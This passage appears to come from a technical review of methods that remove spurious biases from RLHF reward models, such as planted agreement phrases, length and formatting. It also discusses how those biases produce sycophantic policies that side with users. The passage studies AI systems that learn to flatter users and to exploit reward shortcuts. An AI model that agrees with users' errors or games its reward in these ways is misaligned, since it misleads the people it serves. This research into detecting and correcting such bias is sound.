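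The paper also describes the metric inconsistently. Its text first refers to whether any of the 50 responses contains the phrase, then to whether all 50 do, which is the definition used above. The column in its table is headed "Average Percentage". A policy that used the phrase in 95% of its responses to every prompt would score 100% under the "any" definition, 95% as an average and about 8% under the "all 50" definition.

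Under the "all 50" definition, a policy that still uses the phrase in about 97% of its responses would score 19.78%, if the rate is the same for every prompt. The ordinary reward model's 92.67% would then correspond to a rate of 99.8%. But a policy that always uses the phrase on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others would also score about 19.78%. The ranking of the three reward models is therefore clear, but these scores can't establish how large the improvement is.

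Wang and colleagues note that the starting policy already tended to produce the phrase, because it had learned from the chosen responses, but they don't report how often. We therefore can't tell whether the ordinary reward model strengthened this tendency or only preserved it. A reward model that ignored the phrase would not train the policy to drop it. So if the starting policy used the phrase about 80% of the time, as its training examples did, and 19.78% is an average, the conditional reward model must have penalised the phrase.

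These percentages are also a poor measure of the size of the bonus in each reward model. The initial KL coefficient was 0.01, which corresponds to $\beta = 100$ in the idealised training objective. At the optimum, a bonus of 0.1 points would multiply the odds of the phrase by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Real PPO runs stop well short of that optimum, but a small difference between two reward models could still produce a large difference between their policies.

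The main limitation is that the user is never wrong, so a policy that says "Yes, you are right." isn't being sycophantic in the sense of endorsing an error. If the rejected response always gives a different answer from the user's, nothing in the training data distinguishes preferring the truth from preferring the user's answer. The experiment tests whether a reward model stops rewarding a phrase, but not whether its reward margins hold when the user's stance changes.

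### Length, concepts and discrimination

Wang and colleagues tested the same penalty on three other biases. For length, they trained 60 policies with their reward models on the Alpaca dataset, using 10, 20 or 30 bins. They compared these with 56 policies trained with an ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit length penalty. At similar response lengths, policies from both causal versions tended to have higher win rates against the starting model. Larger coefficients made the reward model rank shorter responses higher.

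To measure what they call concept bias, they used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. They altered each dataset so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained models to label reviews as positive or negative. The bias measure is positive if a model leans towards "positive" when the concept appears and negative if it leans towards "negative". The table gives the measure's average absolute value across each dataset's three concepts, and the average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept.

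| Dataset | Bias: ordinary | Bias: conditional | Bias: unconditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: conditional | Accuracy: unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| Amazon | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |

The conditional version had the lowest average bias in all three datasets, but its accuracy on IMDB fell by 16 points. Accuracy also fell on IMDB reviews that don't mention the concept, from 74.4% to 60.6%. A model that guessed at random would have no concept bias, so part of the reduction on IMDB may come from worse classification. The unconditional version left more bias on IMDB but raised accuracy well above the ordinary model's. The two versions used different coefficients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

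The discrimination experiment used HH-RLHF conversations that contain words for age, gender or race. Wang and colleagues sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. The bins are based on the words in the conversation rather than the user's identity. For example, the keywords for the elderly include "old", which could describe a car. After PPO, the policies answered yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Some questions stated race and gender explicitly, and others implied them through a name. The scores measure how much these attributes affected the decision, so lower is better.

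| Model | Attributes stated | Attributes implied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.007 | 0.334 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |

The unconditional version did better here, mostly because of its results on gender. When a name implied the gender, the conditional version scored 0.264, worse than the ordinary model's 0.181, while the unconditional version scored 0.070. One possible reason is that a demographic word in the prompt puts both responses in the same bin. Each bin then contains equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, so differences in quality no longer count as bias in the unconditional penalty. Conditioning would then add little and halve the number of responses in each comparison.

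When the feature is in the prompt, part of the MMD penalty only removes constant shifts in the reward, which don't affect the optimal policy. To reduce discrimination, the penalty must also change how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt.

### Separating the internal state into two parts

The MMD penalty requires someone to name the spurious feature in advance. Yang and colleagues try to avoid this with a reward model called CausalRM. It converts the internal state $h$ into two shorter lists of numbers, $z^c$ for the causal features and $z^n$ for the rest, and only $z^c$ reaches the layer that computes the score. Training combines several terms:

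$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\; L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{r} L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{a} L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_c K_c + \lambda_n K_n.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, computed from $z^c$. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error of a small decoder that reconstructs $h$ from the two lists, and penalizing it keeps the model from discarding most of the information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary that predicts the preferred response from $z^n$ alone. The adversary trains to lower this loss while the rest of the model trains to raise it, which removes information about preferences from $z^n$. $K_c$ and $K_n$ are KL penalties that limit how much each list can store.

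To test the method on sycophancy, Yang and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned a model to open with this phrase 80% of the time. They then added the phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and trained reward models on this data, starting from the fine-tuned model. If the two placements are independent, 64% of pairs have the phrase only on the chosen response and 4% only on the rejected one. The corresponding bonus for the phrase is log(0.64/0.04), about 2.77, twice as large as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

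It isn't obvious why the training objective should remove such a cue. The phrase predicts the label very well, so the preference loss favours storing it in $z^c$, and the adversary helps remove it from $z^n$. The KL penalty limits how much information $z^c$ can store, but a single phrase needs little. Yang and colleagues' theorem that the causal features are recoverable, up to an invertible transformation, doesn't cover this experiment. It assumes several environments in which the spurious features vary, and a learned representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. The experiment trains on one dataset with one planting rate, and no term in the objective compares environments.

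The empirical results are nonetheless good. To test the reward models, Yang and colleagues added the phrase to each response, chosen or rejected, with a probability of 30% and measured how often the models still ranked the pair correctly. The first two columns of results are for HH-RLHF, and the other two are averages over four other datasets.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF, no planting | HH-RLHF, planted | Other data, no planting | Other data, planted |
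|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | – | 66.7% | – | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | – | 67.1% | – | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 62.3% | 61.2% |

GoalRM learns its internal representation by contrasting preferred and dispreferred responses. InfoRM compresses the whole internal state into one short list of numbers, without separating causal features from the others. ODIN, originally designed for length bias, splits the score into a quality part and a part for the known bias. In the MMD row, Yang and colleagues report their own run of the penalty from Wang and colleagues, but don't specify whether they used the conditional version. MMD did only slightly better than InfoRM, even though its training used information about which phrase to ignore.

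The ordinary model lost more accuracy on HH-RLHF than a bonus for the phrase can explain. If the phrase occurs independently in the two test responses, 58% of pairs have it in both or neither, so the bonus cancels out. In another 21%, only the chosen response has it, and in the last 21%, only the rejected one does. Even an overwhelming bonus would leave accuracy at about 62%, because the model would get the first 21% right and the second 21% wrong, but the measured accuracy was 59.2%. The model must also have become worse at judging the answers themselves, probably because the phrase predicted so many labels that there was less to gain from learning about quality.

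Removing the adversary from CausalRM lowers its accuracy on the planted HH-RLHF test from 70.6% to 67.3%. Removing the KL penalty on $z^n$ instead lowers it to 63.9%, and removing both KL penalties lowers it to 46.0%, which is below chance. Removing the reconstruction term changes accuracy by only 0.4 points on this test, but by 2.6 points on the other datasets.

Yang and colleagues also checked that their model still distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. They took correct mathematical solutions and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. This rules out the possibility that CausalRM is invariant only because it gives every response the same score, at least for the separate model they trained on mathematics.

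None of these tests varies the user's stance. "Sure, here is the response:" expresses willingness to answer, not agreement with an opinion. The sycophancy test also covers only the reward model, since no policy was trained on the planted data.

### Penalising what a classifier can recover

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

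$$I(\text{predicted preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\, b),$$

where $b$ records the spurious attribute. For length, $b$ states which of the two responses is longer. Maximising the first term amounts to minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second term is hard to compute directly, so they replace it with an upper bound. A small classifier $q$ looks at the difference between the two responses' internal states, $\Delta h = h_c - h_r$, and tries to guess $b$. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

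$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The penalty compares how well the classifier's prediction for each pair fits that pair's attribute with how well it fits the attributes of the whole batch. If half the pairs have each value of $b$, the penalty is about 1.1 when the classifier gives the correct value a probability of 90%, and zero when it can only guess. The classifier and the reward model take turns training, so the classifier keeps learning to detect any remaining trace of the attribute.

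The model always subtracts the rejected response's state from the chosen one's, so the penalty applies to the difference within a pair whose label is known. This makes it similar to the conditional MMD penalty, and a constant added to both responses cancels. The penalty imposes the right condition when the phrase is placed at random given the label, because if the difference can't be used to tell which response has the phrase, neither can the margin.

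Li and colleagues object that MMD forces the scores of chosen and rejected responses together. This is wrong as stated, because the penalty from Wang and colleagues compares groups with different values of the spurious feature, rather than comparing chosen responses with rejected ones. The objection does apply indirectly to the unconditional version of the penalty, which shrinks score differences that reflect real quality when the phrase accompanies better answers.

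To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 20%, 40% or 80% of the response pairs in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They put it on the chosen response in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs and on the rejected response in the rest. The phrase is therefore a sign of the better answer at 70%, a sign of the worse answer at 30%, and uninformative at 50%.

Li and colleagues tested each reward model on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. Their baselines were an ordinary reward model and InfoRM. They couldn't include Wang and colleagues' method because its code wasn't public. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the clean pairs, then on those with the phrase.

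| Data contaminated | Phrase on chosen response | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 85.2 / 83.1 | 86.0 / 86.6 | 87.5 / 85.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 / 82.6 | 86.3 / 87.2 | 87.4 / 88.6 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4 / 79.7 | 86.4 / 84.0 | 87.2 / 86.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3 / 85.3 | 86.3 / 87.5 | 86.2 / 90.3 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 / 90.7 | 89.5 / 91.9 | 88.0 / 92.2 |

DIR had the highest accuracy on the pairs with the phrase in eight of the nine settings, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust. But a high score on this test doesn't establish invariance, because the phrase is always on the rejected response, and a model that penalises the phrase does better than one that ignores it. The ordinary model in the last row, for example, learned that the phrase marks bad answers, and its accuracy rises by 8.4 points when the phrase appears.

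If a model ignored the phrase, its accuracy wouldn't change at all. In the three settings where the phrase favoured the chosen response, accuracy changed by an average of 3.5 points for the ordinary model, 1.5 for DIR and 1.3 for InfoRM. Across all nine settings, the averages were 3.5, 3.0 and 1.7. By this measure, InfoRM was less sensitive to the phrase than DIR, although DIR was usually more accurate. The figures have no error estimates, so differences of about a point may be noise.

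Li and colleagues also penalised length and the phrase together. With 40% of the data contaminated and the phrase on the chosen response 70% of the time, accuracy on pairs with the phrase was 84.4%, compared with 82.6% for the ordinary model and 88.6% for DIR when it targeted only the phrase. Targeting several biases at once may therefore remove each less thoroughly.

In their formatting experiment, they added pairs in which a response in bold text was labelled better than the same response without bold. These pairs made up 0.7% of the training set. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time, while the one trained with DIR preferred it 51.2% of the time. A few hundred misleading pairs among tens of thousands can therefore create a strong preference when the two responses are otherwise identical.

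Like Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues leave the user's message unchanged. They add "Yes, you are right." regardless of what the user wrote, so there may be nothing to agree with. They trained policies in their length experiments, but not on the data with the phrase.

### From a planted phrase to the user's stance

These experiments show that ordinary Bradley–Terry training can make a reward model favor an irrelevant phrase, and that several methods that don't use swapped data reduce the phrase's influence, often while keeping or improving accuracy. Unlike an audit, they don't require anyone to judge whether a particular preference for the phrase was justified, because the researchers know it has no value.

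But the planted-phrase tests edit the response, and a reward model can pass them yet still fail a test that swaps the user's stated opinion. Shapira and colleagues attribute natural sycophancy to preference data that reward responses for matching the user's premise, and a one-word response such as "Sydney" can do that without an agreement phrase.

Natural agreement is also harder to penalise than a planted phrase. A string search can find the phrase, but detecting agreement requires understanding both the prompt and the response. The phrase can't have influenced the raters because the researchers add it after the responses are labelled, but raters may choose a naturally agreeable answer because it agrees with the user. When they do, the conditional penalty can penalise an unbiased model as if it were biased, as explained earlier. CausalRM needs no detector, but its success with a fixed opening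 phrase doesn't show that it can separate agreement from correctness.

Researchers could bring the experiment much closer to the problem with a small change, planting agreement with the user instead of a phrase. They would keep the two answers and the correct label fixed, and have the user suggest the correct answer in a randomly chosen 80% of the training prompts and the wrong one in the other 20%. An ordinary reward model should then learn a bonus for the user's answer, and researchers could test how well each of the three methods removes it. They could measure directly how much of the bonus remained by reversing the suggestion in the test prompts and comparing the margins.

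## Counterfactual edits of responses in ordinary preference data

Researchers who plant a phrase know which bias they are removing, but developers must correct biases already in their data. Several methods start from ordinary preference pairs and either rewrite a response or pair it with a different prompt, but none reverses the user's opinion. Most target length and formatting, and only one of the studies below measures sycophancy separately.

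### Measuring five biases with rewritten responses

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of responses: length, structure (such as bullet lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one, rewrite the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites so that GPT-4o's general rewriting habits would affect both.

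For sycophancy, every question expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The instructions for the stronger version are to write a more agreeable answer, which may validate the user's perspective and mirror their language.

Let $\Delta s_i$ be the reward model's score for the stronger version of answer $i$ minus its score for the weaker one. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of three human annotators preferred the stronger version, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

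$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the stronger version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can prefer the stronger version as often as people do and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people and the model each prefer the stronger version half the time, but on opposite halves of the questions, miscalibration is 100%.

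Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork preference data. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases testing jargon or vagueness. They preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people liked these too, so the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of the cases testing structure.

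For each feature, the researchers also correlated the difference between two responses with which response was preferred. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but it matters more that, on average, human choices went slightly against the features while the models' choices favoured them.

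Those averages don't apply to sycophancy, where the reward models preferred the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. But when language models were asked to judge the responses directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Human judgements of sycophancy are a weak standard for any model. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement between annotators on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement on sycophancy was 74.1%. Three people each choosing between the two responses at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and would score 75%. The annotators therefore had little or no shared view of which version was better, and a model that disagrees with their majority is partly disagreeing with noise. Agreement on vagueness was 85.7%,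 which makes those judgements a much firmer standard.

### Putting the feature on the rejected response

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither response had the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and kept the label the same. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 such pairs for sycophancy and 750 to 1,000 for each of the other features. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples.

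Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
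| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness and jargon account for more than all of the improvement in average miscalibration. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, but both intervals include zero, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that the training changed sycophancy. The intervals treat the results before and after training as independent samples, although both come from the same questions, so a paired analysis might be more precise.

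Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the rises for structure and sycophancy as overcorrection, because the models had not originally preferred these features more often than people did. The training pairs make overcorrection likely because the feature is always in the rejected response, so penalising it more heavily keeps lowering the loss. The same happens when every added user in a set of stance swaps is wrong. Adding the feature equally often to chosen responses would remove this incentive.

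Overcorrection is less obviously a fault when the feature is flattery. The paper treats the human preference rate as the target, but human raters' preference for agreement is one suspected source of sycophancy. A developer might reasonably want a reward model that rewards flattery less than people do.

General accuracy, measured by average score on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench2), barely changed for any single feature. A model trained on length, jargon and vagueness together lost about 0.9 points on average.

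### Requiring the same score for a paraphrase

A developer can also leave the label out of it and penalise the reward model when an edit that shouldn't matter changes the score. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this with paraphrases. They used a dataset in which people had rated single responses, so each response $y$ comes with a human score $s$. A language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every response, and the reward model minimised

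$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The penalty can compare its two scores directly because both come from the same prompt, whereas a penalty across a stance swap should compare margins.

They tested the result on reWordBench, a version of RewardBench with 28 kinds of changes, including typos, added quotation marks, paraphrases and reformatted mathematical answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

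| RewardBench category | Original, ordinary model | Original, with penalty | Changed, ordinary model | Changed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty made the model less sensitive to changes it had never trained on, but lowered its accuracy on the original questions by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the changed questions the better measure, because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. Even on the changed questions, the penalty made the model less accurate on safety.

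They also tried adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original scores and no penalty. This reduced the loss of accuracy on changed Chat questions from 15.3 points to 12.2, while the penalty reduced it to 7.9. Garg and colleagues also found that logit pairing worked better than augmentation for toxicity classifiers, by a much larger margin.

Some of the 28 changes alter the prompt, but they keep its meaning and don't reverse the user's opinion. Wu and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. They report, without figures, that paraphrasing prompts during training worked less well in preliminary experiments. This is only weak evidence about stance swaps, because a stance swap, unlike a paraphrase, reverses the user's opinion.

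### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, edit either the length or the content of a response while keeping the other fixed. For example, they change the length by adding or removing filler, and the content by removing a detail or replacing a fact.

The first kind is a test. Suppose a reward model prefers response A to the shorter response B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the responses at other lengths, and the researchers count how often the preference reverses. If it reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they call the pair length-biased. By this rule, 47.4% of about 50,000 pairs were biased. The researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer, so the rate in the full dataset could be much lower.

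For a biased pair, the method shortens A to the length of B and trains the model to prefer B. It also trains the model to prefer A to an equally long version of A with worse content. The new label for B comes from the reversal in the reward model's own ranking, and no person checks whether B has the better content. A may have won originally because it was more informative, and shortening it may have removed some of that information.

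The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of one 3-billion-parameter reward model before and after this training. Guessing would score 50% on every row. The last row uses Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the clearly shorter response.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 71.8 | 49.1 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 33.4 | 52.9 |
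| RewardBench, Reasoning | 42.0 | 49.5 |
| Shorter response preferred | 24.9 | 49.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method reduces length bias without compromising general performance. The average RewardBench score rose slightly, from 48.6% to 50.6%. But every score after training is close to 50%, so a model that scored responses at random would show almost the same improvement on the last row and the same loss on Chat. On the harder RewardBench2, the original model's five category scores average 29.3%, compared with 27.6% for the corrected model, although the paper lists the original's average as 25.0%.

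The corrected scores can't be pure noise, however. A policy trained on them wrote responses about half as long as those from a policy trained on the original scores (an average length of 1,118 versus 2,048). It also won 37.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with a reference model, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained on the original scores. The experiments did not test for sycophancy.

### Pairing responses with the wrong prompt

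Length, jargon and paraphrase edits all require someone to choose the irrelevant property in advance. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approach that doesn't. It divides the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the responses together, and artifacts, such as length, bold text and stock phrases, which depend on the responses alone. Moving the responses to another prompt removes the contextual signal but leaves the artifacts unchanged.

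One method adds to each prompt the chosen and rejected responses from two other randomly drawn examples, giving six responses and 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one response was written for the prompt, and it is labeled the winner even if raters had originally rejected it. In the remaining six, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie. If bold text had been a sign of chosen responses, it now also appears in many losing and tied ones.

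Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% for a 9-billion-parameter model that reads both responses at once. A policy trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Neither benchmark measures sycophancy separately from other qualities.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept the mismatched prompts and added edits that change quality. Their method, CROME, uses a language model to identify which attributes matter for each question, such as accuracy or conciseness. The language model then improves or worsens a response on one attribute, and the better version becomes the chosen response in the pair. These pairs teach the reward model which attributes should change the score.

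To teach it what shouldn't, CROME places two responses under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century play become answers to a question about computer cables. If $\Delta$ is the margin between them, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction. Training on ties therefore doesn't push the model to turn a bonus into a penalty, as training on the pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* can.

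Srivastava and colleagues trained all three reward models below on the same preference data, with a 9-billion-parameter base model. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. The last column covers RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is at least 100 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter.

| Reward model | RewardBench, reads both responses | RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | reWordBench | Correct response shorter |
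|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 83.5 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| CROME | 87.8 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 83.2 |

CROME's gains over RRM were largest in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points) for the model that reads both responses. But the Bradley–Terry version of CROME scored 3.3 points below RRM on Chat Hard. On RewardBench2, CROME was more accurate than both other models overall but less accurate than either on mathematics and on following precise instructions. When the testers appended the losing program to the winning one and vice versa, which doesn't affect how either runs, CROME scored 31 points below RRM.

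Srivastava and colleagues list sycophancy among the spurious attributes that reward models exploit, but their main experiments don't measure it. Mismatched prompts also may not remove it. Suppose, as before, that a reward model adds $w$ points for agreement with the user and $b$ points for "You're right". If the prompt is instead a question about computer cables, neither "It's Canberra" nor "You're right, it's Sydney" agrees with the user. The margin then contains $b$ but not $w$, so the tie label pushes the bonus for the phrase towards zero but doesn't change the bonus for agreement. *RRM* is designed to keep contextual signal, which includes agreement because it depends on the prompt.

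RRM's other rule, that a response to the prompt always beats one from another conversation, could even strengthen the bias. The on-topic response may agree with the user, but the off-topic one almost never will, so a larger bonus for agreement lowers the loss. The effect may be small, because the on-topic response should win easily anyway, and the published benchmark scores don't show whether it occurs. CROME drops this rule and uses only the ties.

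CROME's quality edits could help when the user is wrong. If the rejected response endorses the user's error and the language model makes it more accurate, the new pair favours correction over agreement. But if the user is right, making a response less accurate can produce a pair that favours agreement. The bonus the reward model learns for agreement would still depend on how often users are right, as it does in unedited data.

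### Giving less weight to sensitive examples

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses to decide how much the model should learn from each original pair. Fixed rules remove formatting, repetition and filler from the chosen response, and replace confident, flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral ones. The reward model scores the edited versions during training. If $m$ is the original margin and $m_k$ the margin after edit $k$, the sensitivity of the pair is

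$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[m_k < 0],$$

where $\mu$ sets an extra charge for edits that make the rejected response win. The pair's ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is then multiplied by $\max(0.1,\, 1 - s)$. A pair whose margin moves by 0.5 without changing the winner therefore gets half the usual weight.

The sensitivity is an absolute distance, so it depends on the scale of the scores. A margin that falls by a tenth, from 10 to 9, gets the minimum weight of 0.1, while one that falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, gets a higher weight of 0.5.

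The researchers compared DynaCF with ordinary training on HelpSteer3 in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger. On the benchmark's hardest pairs, the smaller model improved from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed, and RewardBench scores rose by 2.3 and 0.6 points.

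When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity to the edits is a poor predictor of which pairs will later lead it to learn them.

Liu, Miao and colleagues tried training on the edited pairs directly, in addition to the reweighting. Average accuracy across three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on the strength of the extra loss. This is weak evidence against using edited copies as training data, because the edits came from simple rules that may have damaged some responses. The comparison also measured only benchmark accuracy, not how far the edits still moved the margin.

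After reweighting, a pair whose chosen response contains flattery still trains the reward model to reward flattery, only less strongly. The evidence against rewarding flattery has to come from other pairs. DynaCF's edits to tone could reduce a preference for flattering phrases, but the researchers did not report results for sycophancy separately.

### Holding the user's opinion fixed

The benchmark gains of RRM, CROME and DynaCF don't show that a reward model ignores the user's stance. Each benchmark question presents only one version of the user, so a model can score well and still favour whichever answer that user prefers. The sycophancy result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is more relevant, but it measures a preference for agreeable wording while the user's opinion stays the same, so it can't predict results like those of the Stanford audit. In that audit, Skywork reward models often stopped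 preferring a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one.

Rewriting a response to be more agreeable may add flattering words and also move the answer closer to the user's opinion. If a reward model gives higher scores for both changes, training it to reject the agreeable version can offset both increases by penalising only the flattering words. As with the "You're right" pairs described earlier, the model would then appear unbiased on such rewrites but still give higher scores to plainly worded answers that side with the user. A policy trained on those scores could learn to agree with users without flattering them.

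Developers still need to edit responses to address biases that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as higher scores for length, jargon or praise for an "insightful question".

The opinion questions written for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* could be used for both tests. A researcher could write a second version of each question, such as "Isn't modern art just as demanding as classical techniques?", and two answers that take opposite sides without addressing the user. The researcher could then compare the margin between the answers under the two questions, without needing the human judgements on which the annotators disagreed so much.

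## Whether the invariance reaches the trained assistant

Users see the answers of a policy trained on a reward model's scores, not the scores themselves, so researchers also need to change the user's stated opinion or identity and compare the policy's answers.

The exact solution of the training objective given earlier predicts what they should find. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two versions of a prompt, and let $D$ measure how much more the policy favours response $y_1$ over $y_2$ under $x$ than under $x'$:

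$$D = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x')}{\pi(y_2\mid x')}.$$

Training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so

$$D_{\text{trained}} = D_{\text{start}} + \beta\,[m(x) - m(x')],$$

where $m$ is the reward margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. If the reward model ignores the user's stance, the two margins are equal and training leaves $D$ unchanged. The policy doesn't become more sensitive to the user's opinion, but it keeps any sensitivity it already had.

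Suppose the starting policy answers "Sydney" to half of the users who suggest Sydney and to 10% of those who suggest Canberra. With $\beta = 2$, the leaning and invariant reward models from the Australian example have very different effects on the share of "Sydney" answers:

| Policy | User suggests Sydney | User suggests Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% |
| Trained on the leaning reward model | 88% | under 0.001% |
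| Trained on the invariant reward model | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the odds of "Sydney" are still nine times higher when the user suggests it. This hardly matters, because the reward model scores the correct answer higher, which has made "Sydney" rare. But on a question with no correct answer, such as whether cats or dogs are better, an invariant reward model with a margin of zero would leave the shares at 50% and 10%.

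Real training only approximates this solution, so experiments have to establish how much of the prediction holds.

### Prompt pairs for race and gender

The most direct experiment tests identity rather than opinion. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 prompt pairs, of which 1,636 differ only in race (black or white) and 946 only in gender (female or male). One language model wrote the pairs, and another checked and labelled them, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts.

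| Label | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these labels involve contestable judgements about when race or gender should matter.

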